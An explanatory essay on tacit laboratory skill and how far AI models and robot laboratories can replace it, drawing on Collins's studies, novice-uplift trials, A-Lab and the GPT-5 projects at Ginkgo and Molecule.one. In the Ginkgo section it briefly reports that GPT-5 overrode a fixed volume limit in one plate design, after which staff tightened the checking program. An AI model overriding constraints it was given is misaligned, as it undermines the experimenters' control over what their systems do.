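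The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. His 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others but can't say how. Polanyi argued that all science depends partly on such knowledge.

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied laboratory skill among physicists who were trying to copy a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. It was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven and later at five laboratories in North America.

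Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone who had worked there. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

Even the experts didn't know which details mattered. One of the Canadian physicists realised, only because of long experience, that another group's laser worked thanks to an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had thought unimportant. Other details mattered less than people believed. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and couldn't make them. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American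 one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Rivalry explains part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". So the study shows that the physicists' articles left out essential knowledge, but it doesn't show that this knowledge couldn't be written down. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though the first American group to use it began by phoning its authors to check the measurements.

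### What scientific papers leave out

A later case shows more clearly what scientists can learn from a visit. For about 20 years, a Moscow team had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time. It reported quality factors, which measure how long the ringing lasts, of up to 400 million, while Western laboratories couldn't get above about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how physicists in Glasgow passed 100 million in June 1999, with a Moscow physicist working beside them. A week in Moscow and a week with the same physicist in Glasgow the year before hadn't been enough.

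The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and the thread must drain as little of the vibration as possible. The Glasgow group learned from the visitor to use a much shorter thread, and to accept a poorer vacuum in trial runs, which halved the pumping time. They also learned to keep making tiny adjustments for days before believing a disappointing result. The thread needed a little grease, and the visitor sometimes ran it across the bridge of his nose to supply it. Only some people's skin had the right grease, so the Glasgow notebooks record switching "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

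Collins sorts unwritten laboratory knowledge into five kinds. Experimenters may keep their tricks to themselves, or journals may have no room for them. Experimenters may not realise that a newcomer needs to be told something. They may be able to show something but not describe it, such as how much grease is enough. They may do something important out of habit without noticing. And people can do some things, such as speak their own language correctly, without knowing how.

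Papers also leave out most of what went wrong. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists other things that researchers learn but rarely publish: which chemicals vary between suppliers, which published recipes need adjusting, and which results look too clean to be true. In battery research, several groups may test a family of materials and drop it without publishing the failure, so a model that learned from the papers would have no reason to avoid it.

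Some laboratory skill depends on touch and timing. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 laboratory and field scientists. They included researchers who make fuel capsules for nuclear fusion experiments and judge partly by feel whether a capsule is right, and a biochemist who hurries between incubators, centrifuges and sterile benches to keep cells alive. Most of the 12 used AI, but mainly at their desks. The sample is small and leans towards early-career scientists, so it shows what kinds of difficulty exist, not how common they are.

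Scientists can sometimes work out for themselves what others haven't told them. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had independently matched the Moscow result with a different suspension. *A little knowledge* (2014), a *Nature* editorial that discusses the sapphire case, calls the significance of this kind of expertise "moot".

### Novices with an AI adviser

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI advice can make up for missing laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the best language models of the time, and the other 76 the internet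 alone.

The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The five tasks covered basic techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive and joining pieces of DNA.

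Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, against five without (6.6 percent), a difference that chance easily explains. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it could have missed a useful effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

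The AI group did get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the others got that far. In the cell-growing task, the AI group had a success rate of 69 percent, against 55 percent for the others, and took about six days less. The AI group struggled to join DNA, partly because the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. These are desk-work errors, which better models could fix without anyone's manual skill improving.

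Novices with and without access to AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that some of what they lacked was easier to show than to describe. Between the second week and the eighth, faith in AI fell among those with access to it and rose among those without.

The cell-growing result also counts against the idea that laboratory skill passes only from person to person. Biologists traditionally learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI managed the task using only web pages and videos. Yet about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core set, so learning one technique didn't get them through the whole sequence.

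Novices gain much more from AI when the task is on a computer than when it is at the bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). This gain can't be compared exactly with the gain at the bench, because accuracy on questions and success in the lab are different measures, but the difference is large.

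One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Most of the experts and forecasters who predicted the trial's outcome expected AI to help more. The organiser also warns that the trial may understate what the models could do, because participants were still learning to use them and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

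### Experts with an AI adviser

In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 chose the experiments and trained scientists carried them out. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on cloning, the routine procedure for joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy them. In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variants of the joining step. The scientists ran them, counted the bacterial colonies that grew, and gave the best results back to the model. People answered the model's questions but gave it no other advice.

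After five rounds, plus one round on the step that gets the DNA into the bacteria, the best combination yielded 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Changes to the joining step gave only a 2.6-fold gain. The rest came from concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA, which biologists generally avoid because they consider the cells fragile. The cells tolerated it well, so in this case the unwritten rule was wrong, or at least too cautious, and a model that didn't follow it did better.

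Cloning was a favourable choice for the model because it resembled the tasks that coding agents learn from. Each round took only a day or two, and the number of colonies gave a clear score. The first tests measured each variant only once, and when the scientists retested the best eight, many of the gains shrank. OpenAI also compared the result with the starting protocol, not with what biologists could have achieved in the same time.

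Red Queen's scientists could follow a two-line suggestion because they already knew how to handle cells and could tell a bad proposal from a failed attempt at a good one. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't do this, since they may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. But experts may gain less because they already know much of the information a model would provide. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they can't settle the matter. A randomised trial with experienced biologists would, but METR expects such trials to be much harder to run and urges researchers to start piloting them.

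Some experts have a further reason to ignore AI advice. A neuroscientist in Hou and colleagues' study trains each rat for months, then implants sensors in its brain in an operation that lasts eight to 16 hours. One bad suggestion could waste all that work, so the time AI saves has to be worth the risk.

Models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025. On OpenAI's test of predicting how changes to a real laboratory protocol would affect the result, its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, scores 63.2 percent, against 55.8 percent for GPT-5.5. Newer models should make fewer of the desk errors that slowed the novices. With better vision, they may also be able to judge from a camera image whether the cells in a dish are healthy. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much of the barrier was bad advice and how much was lack of practice.

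### Why laboratory work is hard for robots

Robots could avoid the problem of teaching people by doing the work themselves. Industrial robots have long been good at repeating one movement on identical objects that are always in the same place, but laboratory work is rarely that uniform. To pick up an unfamiliar object, a robot has to estimate its shape, weight and slipperiness, and then correct its grip as it moves. A grip strong enough to hold a fragile object may also break it.

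Liquids are harder still for robots to handle. They have no fixed shape, and many are transparent, which makes them hard to detect with a camera. A thick liquid clings to the inside of a pipette, the tool biologists use to move small volumes, and a foamy one traps air. The same movement can therefore deliver different amounts, and a shortfall of a tenth is hard to see in the tube.

The cloning project tested these difficulties with a robot that followed written instructions to put DNA into bacteria. A company called Robot on Rails helped build it. When the robot ran both protocols, the improved one beat the standard one 2.13-fold, close to the 2.39-fold gain that people got. But the robot produced about a tenth as many colonies as people did with either protocol. OpenAI says the robot's liquid handling, its temperature control and the subtleties of cell handling need improvement. Such a robot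 can already rank two protocols, but it would be a poor choice for an experiment that needs every cell to survive.

General-purpose robots are improving quickly. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. Some language models that were not built to control robots can now do so. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

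A program that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked three coding agents to write programs for pushing a T-shaped block into position. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed with real robot arms because friction and the block's movement varied between attempts.

The same project shows how robots can learn skills without a human teacher. People gave the agents a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, which the agents used to write software that judged whether an attempt had worked. The agents also wrote software that put the objects back for the next attempt. They then improved the robots' control programs without human help, reaching 99 percent success at tasks such as fitting pins into four-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. Eight robots sharing what they learned mastered the pin task in about 40 minutes,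 while one robot took more than an hour and a half. Automatic checks and resets, which made coding easy to learn, can evidently work for physical skills too.

The 99 percent figure allows up to eight retries. If each try were independent, a robot that succeeded only 45 percent of the time would reach 99 percent within eight tries. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from a mistake is itself a skill, which is true for pins. But a robot that drops a tissue sample or contaminates a dish can't undo the mistake and try again.

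### Twenty steps in a row

Laboratory protocols are long, and one mistake can ruin everything that follows. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and failures are independent, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. A robot with 96 percent success at each step would complete a 20-step protocol 44 percent of the time.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
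| 90 percent | 35 percent | 12 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 96 percent | 66 percent | 44 percent | 13 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 82 percent | 61 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 98 percent | 95 percent |

To finish a 20-step procedure nine times out of ten, a robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.5 percent of the time. A robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time at each step would have to make one-eighth as many mistakes to reach that rate, so it may look nearly perfect in a demonstration and still be far from reliable.

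Real failures are often not independent. A badly calibrated robot may fail at the same step every time until somebody fixes it, and then work perfectly. A robot can also correct its own mistakes. If it detected every failure and could redo the step once, its success rate per step would rise from 96 to 99.84 percent, and it would finish 20 steps 97 percent of the time. If it could detect and redo only half its failures, it would finish about 66 percent of the time. Improving error detection may therefore help more than making the robot's movements more precise.

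When failures are obvious and materials are cheap, a 44 percent success rate may be good enough, since the laboratory can run the protocol two or three times. Hidden failures do more damage, because if a robot kills some of the cells without detecting it, a good drug can look useless. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, warn that a single completed run shows that something is possible but is little evidence of how often it will work. They apply this to both robot arms and integrated robot laboratories.

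### Can recordings capture the skill?

Polanyi's example of recognising a face is now a good argument for automation. Nobody has written down a full set of rules for it, yet phones can do it because engineers trained software on large numbers of photographs. Machines may be able to learn from examples even when people can't put the knowledge into words. Cameras, instrument logs and force sensors could supply those examples for laboratory work.

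The sapphire experiment gives a way to judge how much laboratory skill could be written down or given to a robot. The table lists Collins's five kinds of knowledge. The entries in the last column are judgements, not findings.

| Why it goes unwritten | Example from the sapphire work | Could a recording capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept back, or no room in the journal | Using a poorer vacuum for trial runs | Yes, in the instrument's log |
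| The expert doesn't think to mention it | Using a very short thread | Yes, on video |
| Easier to show than to describe | How much grease is enough | Partly; a camera sees the grease, and a sensor would have to measure the tightness of the clamp |
| Nobody has noticed that it matters | The choice of thread | Yes, but someone still has to work out that it mattered |
| People do it without knowing how | None, since both groups had similar training | Unclear |

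Recordings would therefore preserve most of what the Glasgow group had to learn in person. Failed attempts can be valuable too. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which chemists trained a model on their unpublished failed attempts to make new crystals. The model predicted the right conditions for new attempts better than experienced chemists did.

But a video shows everything the expert did, and doesn't indicate that the thread matters more than the expert's other habits. To learn which details matter, a model needs many attempts with different outcomes, and only a handful of laboratories were measuring sapphire. Recording is also difficult in some of the laboratories where it would help most. Hou and colleagues visited a fusion laboratory that bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks to prevent contamination, and a neuroscientist told them that wireless signals can interfere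 with brain recordings.

The skill needed for a new experiment also can't be recorded at first, because nobody has it yet. Collins argues that as long as science develops, experiments will keep going through a stage when even the people doing them don't fully understand what makes them work. A library of recorded techniques would therefore cover the newest research less well than established methods.

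Scientists can also remove the need for skill by redesigning the procedure. Collins describes difficult techniques eventually becoming "turnkey" methods that anyone can use. The standard way of joining DNA became popular partly because it takes place in one tube at one temperature. Robots could practise many simple, repeatable steps like this until they were reliable. But neither a robot nor a model could practise implanting sensors in a rat's brain thousands of times, because a surgeon gets one attempt per animal and each animal takes months to train.

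## What have robot laboratories achieved?

Engineers have been building robot laboratories for almost two decades, choosing procedures that a machine can repeat thousands of times, such as moving liquid between plates or heating powder. They have mostly avoided delicate work like implanting sensors in a rat's brain. When software also uses each result to choose the next experiment, researchers call the system a self-driving laboratory. These laboratories have made useful findings, mostly on problems with a fixed list of ingredients and a measurable property to improve. People have still chosen the problems, supplied the materials and dealt with the breakdowns.

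### Adam, the mobile chemist and the first cloud laboratories

Adam, a robotic system that Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales described in 2009, was one of the first machines to make a discovery largely on its own. Biologists knew that baker's yeast carries out certain chemical reactions but hadn't found the genes responsible. Adam's software used a model of yeast metabolism to pick out candidate genes. Its robots then measured how well strains that lacked a candidate gene grew on various nutrients. Adam tested 20 hypotheses linking genes to reactions and found support for 12. People had built the model and the strain collection, and they kept the machine stocked and confirmed some of the results by hand.

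A later robot scientist, Eve, looked for drugs by screening a library of compounds, retesting the promising ones and learning which chemical structures to try next (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*). In an economic model, choosing compounds this way did better than standard screening.

In 2020, a group at the University of Liverpool put a 1.75-metre-tall robot on wheels in an ordinary chemistry laboratory. It carried samples between instruments designed for people, so the group didn't have to rebuild them. The robot ran about 700 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst six times as efficient as the starting point, according to Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*. Hebenstreit and colleagues counted this run as a fortyfold speed-up. The chemists had chosen the ingredients, and the search program, which had no knowledge of chemistry, only adjusted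 the amounts.

Other companies rented out their robots through cloud laboratories, which are automated laboratories that customers use remotely through software. At Emerald Cloud Lab in California, scientists submit experiments as code and machines carry them out. Coscientist, a system that used the language model GPT-4, worked from Emerald's documentation to write code in the lab's command language and ran a test measurement there. Zhu and colleagues regard Emerald as evidence that a fully programmable laboratory can survive as a business.

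Several early companies did worse. Transcriptic, which began a similar service in 2012, later became Strateos and switched from renting out its own robots to equipping clients' laboratories. A shared laboratory needs many customers who want the procedures it already offers. Zymergen, which used robots to engineer microbes, went public in 2021 at a value of about $3 billion. Its robots could make thousands of microbes without producing one that sold, and within months the company warned investors that it expected almost no product revenue. In 2022 a rival agreed to buy it for about $300 million.

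Self-driving laboratories did better as research tools, especially in materials science. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a 2026 review, describes a German system that could make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, per working day. A related system varied ten settings and reached efficiencies above 23 percent with a newer type of solar cell. Laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka worked together to search for materials that emit laser light. They made and tested more than 1,000 candidates and identified 21 top performers, but connecting the five laboratories took custom engineering that wouldn't work for another site.

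### A-Lab's 41 new materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders like those used in batteries and ceramics. In November 2023, its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71 percent.

The targets were combinations of elements that should be stable, according to calculations from the Materials Project, a public database, and from Google DeepMind. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* describes how the laboratory tried to make them. Language models trained on published recipes proposed which powders to mix and how to heat them. Robots prepared the samples, heated them and measured them by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each compound gives a characteristic pattern.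 Software compared the measured pattern with the expected one. When a recipe failed, another program used thermodynamics to choose a better one.

Within six weeks, chemists at Princeton and University College London posted a critique, later published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They went through A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Their main objections were that software couldn't yet interpret powder diffraction patterns reliably and that the predictions had ignored disorder. The calculations put each element in its own place in the crystal, but similar elements often share places in real crystals. A supposedly new compound may therefore be a known disordered one, and the two can have very similar diffraction patterns.

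Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team responded in an *Author Correction* that was reported in the news in January 2026. They explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. This confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and left the other four inconclusive, so the success rate fell to 63 percent.

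The corrected result is still respectable. The laboratory made most of the compounds it attempted, and its software correctly identified the products in at least 90 percent of the cases it counted as successes. But the result no longer includes the claim that got most of the attention, the discovery of dozens of new materials. Two reviews, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* and *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, still give the old figure of 41 compounds from 58 targets.

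### What it takes to keep A-Lab running

A-Lab's engineers have published unusually detailed records of its faults. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the laboratory handled about 3,500 samples over a year and a half. The table shows how often each task went wrong. A "complete failure" means neither the software nor the staff could rescue the task.

| Task | Times run | Any fault | Complete failure |
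|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing and mixing powders | 333 | 1.2 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Heating in a box furnace | 403 | 5.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Heating in a controlled gas | 27 | 22 percent | 7.4 percent |
| Grinding and collecting the product | 2,818 | 4.2 percent | 1.0 percent |
| X-ray diffraction | 2,658 | 4.7 percent | 1.2 percent |

These rates are low for a research machine. If faults are independent, a sample that goes through a box furnace has about a 93 percent chance of avoiding a complete failure. But the laboratory runs so many tasks that the faults add up to roughly 270, about one every two days. The robot heats samples in batches, so one furnace failure can spoil eight of them.

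The software clears or reports many faults during a run. Its engineers had written 15 error routines for grinding and 11 for diffraction, and about three-quarters of the faults in those two tasks ended without a complete failure. They had written only two routines for heating, and 15 percent of its faults ended that way. Fei and colleagues expect these rates to improve as they add routines, though some faults come from worn-out hardware that someone has to replace.

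People also do planned work, refilling supplies and storing finished samples. In 75 batches they heated the samples themselves in furnaces outside the system to get more done.

A-Lab now runs through the night, as Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. Its robots bake powders, scan them and measure how well battery materials conduct ions, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. The work stops if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. At night, a graduate student then gets an email and a Slack message and tries to fix the problem remotely, using the laboratory's cameras. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the laboratory, says the team is also interested in whether it can build an AI "that acts like a scientist". For now, people set the direction of research and improve the machines.

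Sisson also reports that the laboratory iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier records. A-Lab processed 3,500 samples in a year and a half, an average of between six and seven a day. If that were 100 times a person's rate, a person would finish one sample about every two weeks, which seems too slow for mixing, baking and scanning a powder. Either the laboratory has become much faster since 2024, or the comparison includes the time people take to analyse results and plan the next experiment. Researchers submitted 149 samples on the busiest day up to mid-2024, so the laboratory's capacity may be far above its average output.

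### How GPT-5 ran experiments at Ginkgo

A-Lab's designers built its planning software for one kind of chemistry. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, reported using GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, to plan experiments aimed at making cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this method, biologists break open bacteria and collect the extract, which contains the machinery that builds proteins. They add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and other chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so finding a good mixture takes many trials.

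The protein they chose glows green, so a brighter mixture contains more of it. Measuring brightness gave GPT-5 an automatic score, like those used to train coding agents.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, explain how each round worked:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures, four copies of each, plus controls and known amounts of the protein for comparison.
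2. A checking program rejected any design that used unavailable ingredients, broke the volume limits or left out controls. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed, because some failed this check.
3. Other software turned the accepted designs into instructions for the robots, using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written.
4. The robots filled the wells. Each instrument sits on its own cart with a robot arm, and a track carries plates from cart to cart.
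5. The plates usually stayed at 30°C for 20 hours, and then a machine measured the glow.
6. GPT-5 received the results, analysed them, wrote a notebook entry with new hypotheses and designed the next round.

The team changed the conditions as it went along.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no earlier results to work from |
| 2 | 32 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Some of the extra chemicals that GPT-5 had asked for |
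| 4 | 48 | A computer, internet access, the best rival recipe, more detailed data, new DNA and better extract |
| 5 | 62 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | Experts' criteria for grading GPT-5's reasoning |

These rounds covered 480 plates, and the whole project tested more than 36,000 mixtures on over 580 plates in six months. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, and the team tightened the checking program to prevent a repeat. In the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well contained only two sugars.

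Ginkgo's staff did more than load the machines. In the first round, copies of the same mixture often differed by more than 40 percent. GPT-5 criticised this in its notebook, and the staff diluted some solutions and reformulated others so that the robots could dispense them accurately. The typical variation fell to 17 percent. The staff also bought the chemicals GPT-5 suggested, made the cell extract and improved the process for making it.

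### Where the saving came from

The project reduced the cost of the protein to $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, which a group at Northwestern University released in August 2025.

The 40 percent reduction in cost per gram of protein came from a cheaper mixture and a higher yield. A litre of the best mixture cost about $1,280, which is 23 percent less than the $1,676 for the Northwestern recipe. It yielded 3.04 grams of protein, 27 percent more than the Northwestern recipe's 2.39 grams.

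Most of the saving per litre came from using less extract and DNA, not from GPT-5's choice of chemicals. Extract and DNA make up more than 90 percent of the cost of the Northwestern recipe, and Ginkgo's robots put the same, smaller amount of each into every well. Even if all the other ingredients had been free, that would have accounted for only about $170 of the roughly $390 saved per litre. GPT-5's contribution was to find mixtures that gave more protein despite containing less extract and DNA, which is harder than simply using less.

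Some of the higher yield may also have other causes. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that the biggest improvement came when GPT-5 got new tools and the Northwestern group's rival recipe, but that the DNA and extract improved at the same time. GPT-5 had suggested several of the recipe's key ingredients before it saw the group's paper, so it wasn't simply copying.

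The record also depended on manual work, as the $422 figure comes from tests in which staff retested the best mixtures by hand in two-millilitre tubes. The record mixture made only a tenth as much protein in the robots' small wells, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. GPT-5 did find another mixture that made 0.72 grams per litre in the small wells, nearly three times the estimate for the Northwestern recipe, though its results varied widely.

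OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the project covered only one protein and one kind of reaction. When the team tried to make 12 other proteins with one of its best mixtures, a standard laboratory test detected only six, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

The chemistry took only five days of the six-month project, at 20 hours for each of six rounds. The last three rounds took two months, or nearly three weeks each, even though the model could design a plate quickly. Smith and colleagues mention busy periods when plates waited up to ten hours longer than planned, and the team also had to prepare and run dozens of plates in each round. More machines and staff could shorten such a project considerably.

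### A reaction that the model expected to be less useful

*A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes a project with Molecule.one, a company that automates chemistry, in which GPT-5.4 had more freedom. Chemists asked the model to improve one of several types of reaction, and it produced and ranked thousands of proposals. The chemists reviewed the highest-ranked ones and chose four to test. Maria, Molecule.one's AI system, turned the four proposals into detailed instructions and ran them in an automated laboratory.

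The most successful proposal concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which forms the carbon–nitrogen bonds common in medicines. The reaction works poorly with an important family of starting materials called primary sulfonamides. GPT-5.4 suggested adding mild oxidants, including a compound called TEMPO. After 10,080 reactions in two rounds, the average yield (the share of the possible product that a reaction makes) rose from 16.6 to 25.2 percent, and the share of reactions with yields above 30 percent rose from 15.6 to 37.5 percent. Chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand at a larger scale, and TEMPO improved 11 of them.

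In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, the project's lead at Molecule.one (sjastrzebski) notes that GPT-5.4 described TEMPO as useful for studying how the reaction works but unlikely to raise the yield. If the laboratory could have run only a few experiments, the model would probably have dropped it. The discovery therefore owed at least as much to the laboratory's ability to run many experiments as to good reasoning.

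People wrote the prompts, steered the model between phases and corrected the experimental plans. Their largest correction ruled out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the oxidants. They also prepared the materials and wrote the paper. The whole process took three months.

Four outside chemists reviewed the paper and judged the finding new. OpenAI says reproduction by another laboratory would be a stronger test. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, says in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026) that the company has published its protocols but doesn't currently plan to release the raw data from the automated reactions. Experiments supported two of the other three proposals that chemists selected and disproved the third.

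### Why each laboratory is custom-built

A-Lab's control software handles 28 devices of 16 types. Seven of these are entries that keep track of racks and of samples that people heat themselves. The rest are machines, including furnaces, robot arms, a scale and a vial labeler. The devices use several communication methods, and engineers had to write a separate adapter for each device type. Ginkgo's carts come from a single company and share hardware and control software, but staff still wrote the protocols.

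Manufacturers sell instruments with their own software and command formats, so each new laboratory must redo the work of connecting them. Zhu and colleagues compare this to connecting every AI agent to every instrument separately, which would take 500 connections for 10 agents and 50 instruments. With a common interface, each agent and each instrument would need only one connection, or 60 in total.

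Manufacturers have already solved a physical version of this problem by agreeing on the outer size of the plastic plate, 127.76 by 85.48 millimetres, so that one company's robot can place a plate in another company's reader. This is partly why experiments on plates were among the easiest to automate. A-Lab's powders don't come on plates, and Ceder's team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the lab's robots could start it.

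SiLA 2, the most mature open standard for instrument commands, lets a program list an instrument's commands and run them. But the program must already know exactly which command it needs. An AI agent starts from a goal, and it needs to know what an instrument can do, what would be unsafe and how far to trust the result. The Lab Agent Protocol, which Zhu and colleagues propose, would give each instrument a machine-readable description of its abilities and physical limits. An agent would reserve an instrument before using it and get a person's permission for dangerous steps. Every measurement would come with its units, calibration and uncertainty. The protocol is only a design so far, so nobody knows whether it would work in practice or whether manufacturers would adopt it.

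Better software doesn't remove all the custom work, because laboratories also keep changing their procedures. To move a procedure from a person to a liquid-handling robot, an expert has to program it, measure the position of every container and tune the robot for each liquid. If that takes 40 hours and each robot run then saves a person two hours, it takes 20 runs to recover the setup time. A laboratory that changes its procedure every five runs would therefore spend less time working by hand.

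Writing adapters and robot programs is software work, so AI that writes code should directly help with this part of physical experiments. If it cut the setup to four hours, the robot would break even after two runs. The actual gain will be smaller, though, because engineers still have to test the program with real liquids and containers.

### Catching errors before they ruin an experiment

A program for a laboratory robot can be correct as code and still instruct the robot to do something impossible. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system meant to catch such mistakes. VERID keeps a detailed model of the robot's workbench, including the position of every container and the amount of liquid in each well, and runs the agent's program on a copy of that model before the robot moves.

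In one test, an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the move because the tips needed 72 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the agent switched to seven tips. Later, a communication fault stopped the robot while it was measuring the last of four dyes. VERID had kept track of the finished steps, so the robot continued from that point.

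Some errors appear only in the results. The agent noticed that one pipette channel seemed to deliver 28 to 47 percent less dye than the others. It designed comparisons and found that this channel was working properly and the other seven were delivering too much, because dye from an earlier step had coated the inside of their tips. In another case, the agent blamed poor mixing for a bad dilution, but a person watching the video found that the tips were too close to the bottom of the wells.

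VERID is real progress on errors that can spoil data without stopping the robot, but Google tested it only on water and food colouring, which keep well and cost almost nothing. Delley and colleagues chose these to separate the robot's errors from the complications of biology. Living cells would bring back those complications, and a wasted run would cost much more. Simulation also can't free a jammed rack, so a laboratory would still need a person or a more capable robot.

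### Where life scientists find AI useful

People who work in life science have so far reported little benefit from AI in the wet lab, where scientists handle liquids, cells and chemicals. In a survey by the nonprofit Pistoia Alliance, described in the trade magazine R&D World, only 1 percent of respondents saw value from AI there. Thirteen percent saw value in automating workflows and experiments, and 54 percent said that teams working on regulatory submissions and reports were benefiting.

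These answers fit the pattern of AI helping first with documents and code. But they describe current practice, and many laboratories have no robots for an AI to control, so the answers don't show how useful AI would be in a laboratory like Ginkgo's.

Ashu Singhal, the president of Benchling, which sells software to laboratories, divides experiments into rough thirds. In his view, companies should automate the first third, which is repetitive, themselves and can send the second to outside contractors. The last third consists of one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automation. Singhal has a commercial interest in laboratories that mix people and machines, but his division is consistent with setup time being easier to justify for experiments that are repeated often. The clearest gain at one of Benchling's customers came from repetitive work. A group at Merck that runs the same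 tests on more than a million patient samples from vaccine trials reported a tenfold gain in efficiency after rebuilding its work around automation.

Investors are funding attempts to automate much more. R&D World reports that Lila Sciences has $235 million for its planned "AI Science Factories". Medra has raised $52 million for robots that, according to its chief executive, can work with over three-quarters of the instruments already in laboratories. If that is right, Medra could avoid much of the custom wiring, as the Liverpool group did. But the best-documented scientific results still come from projects like those at Berkeley, Ginkgo and Molecule.one.

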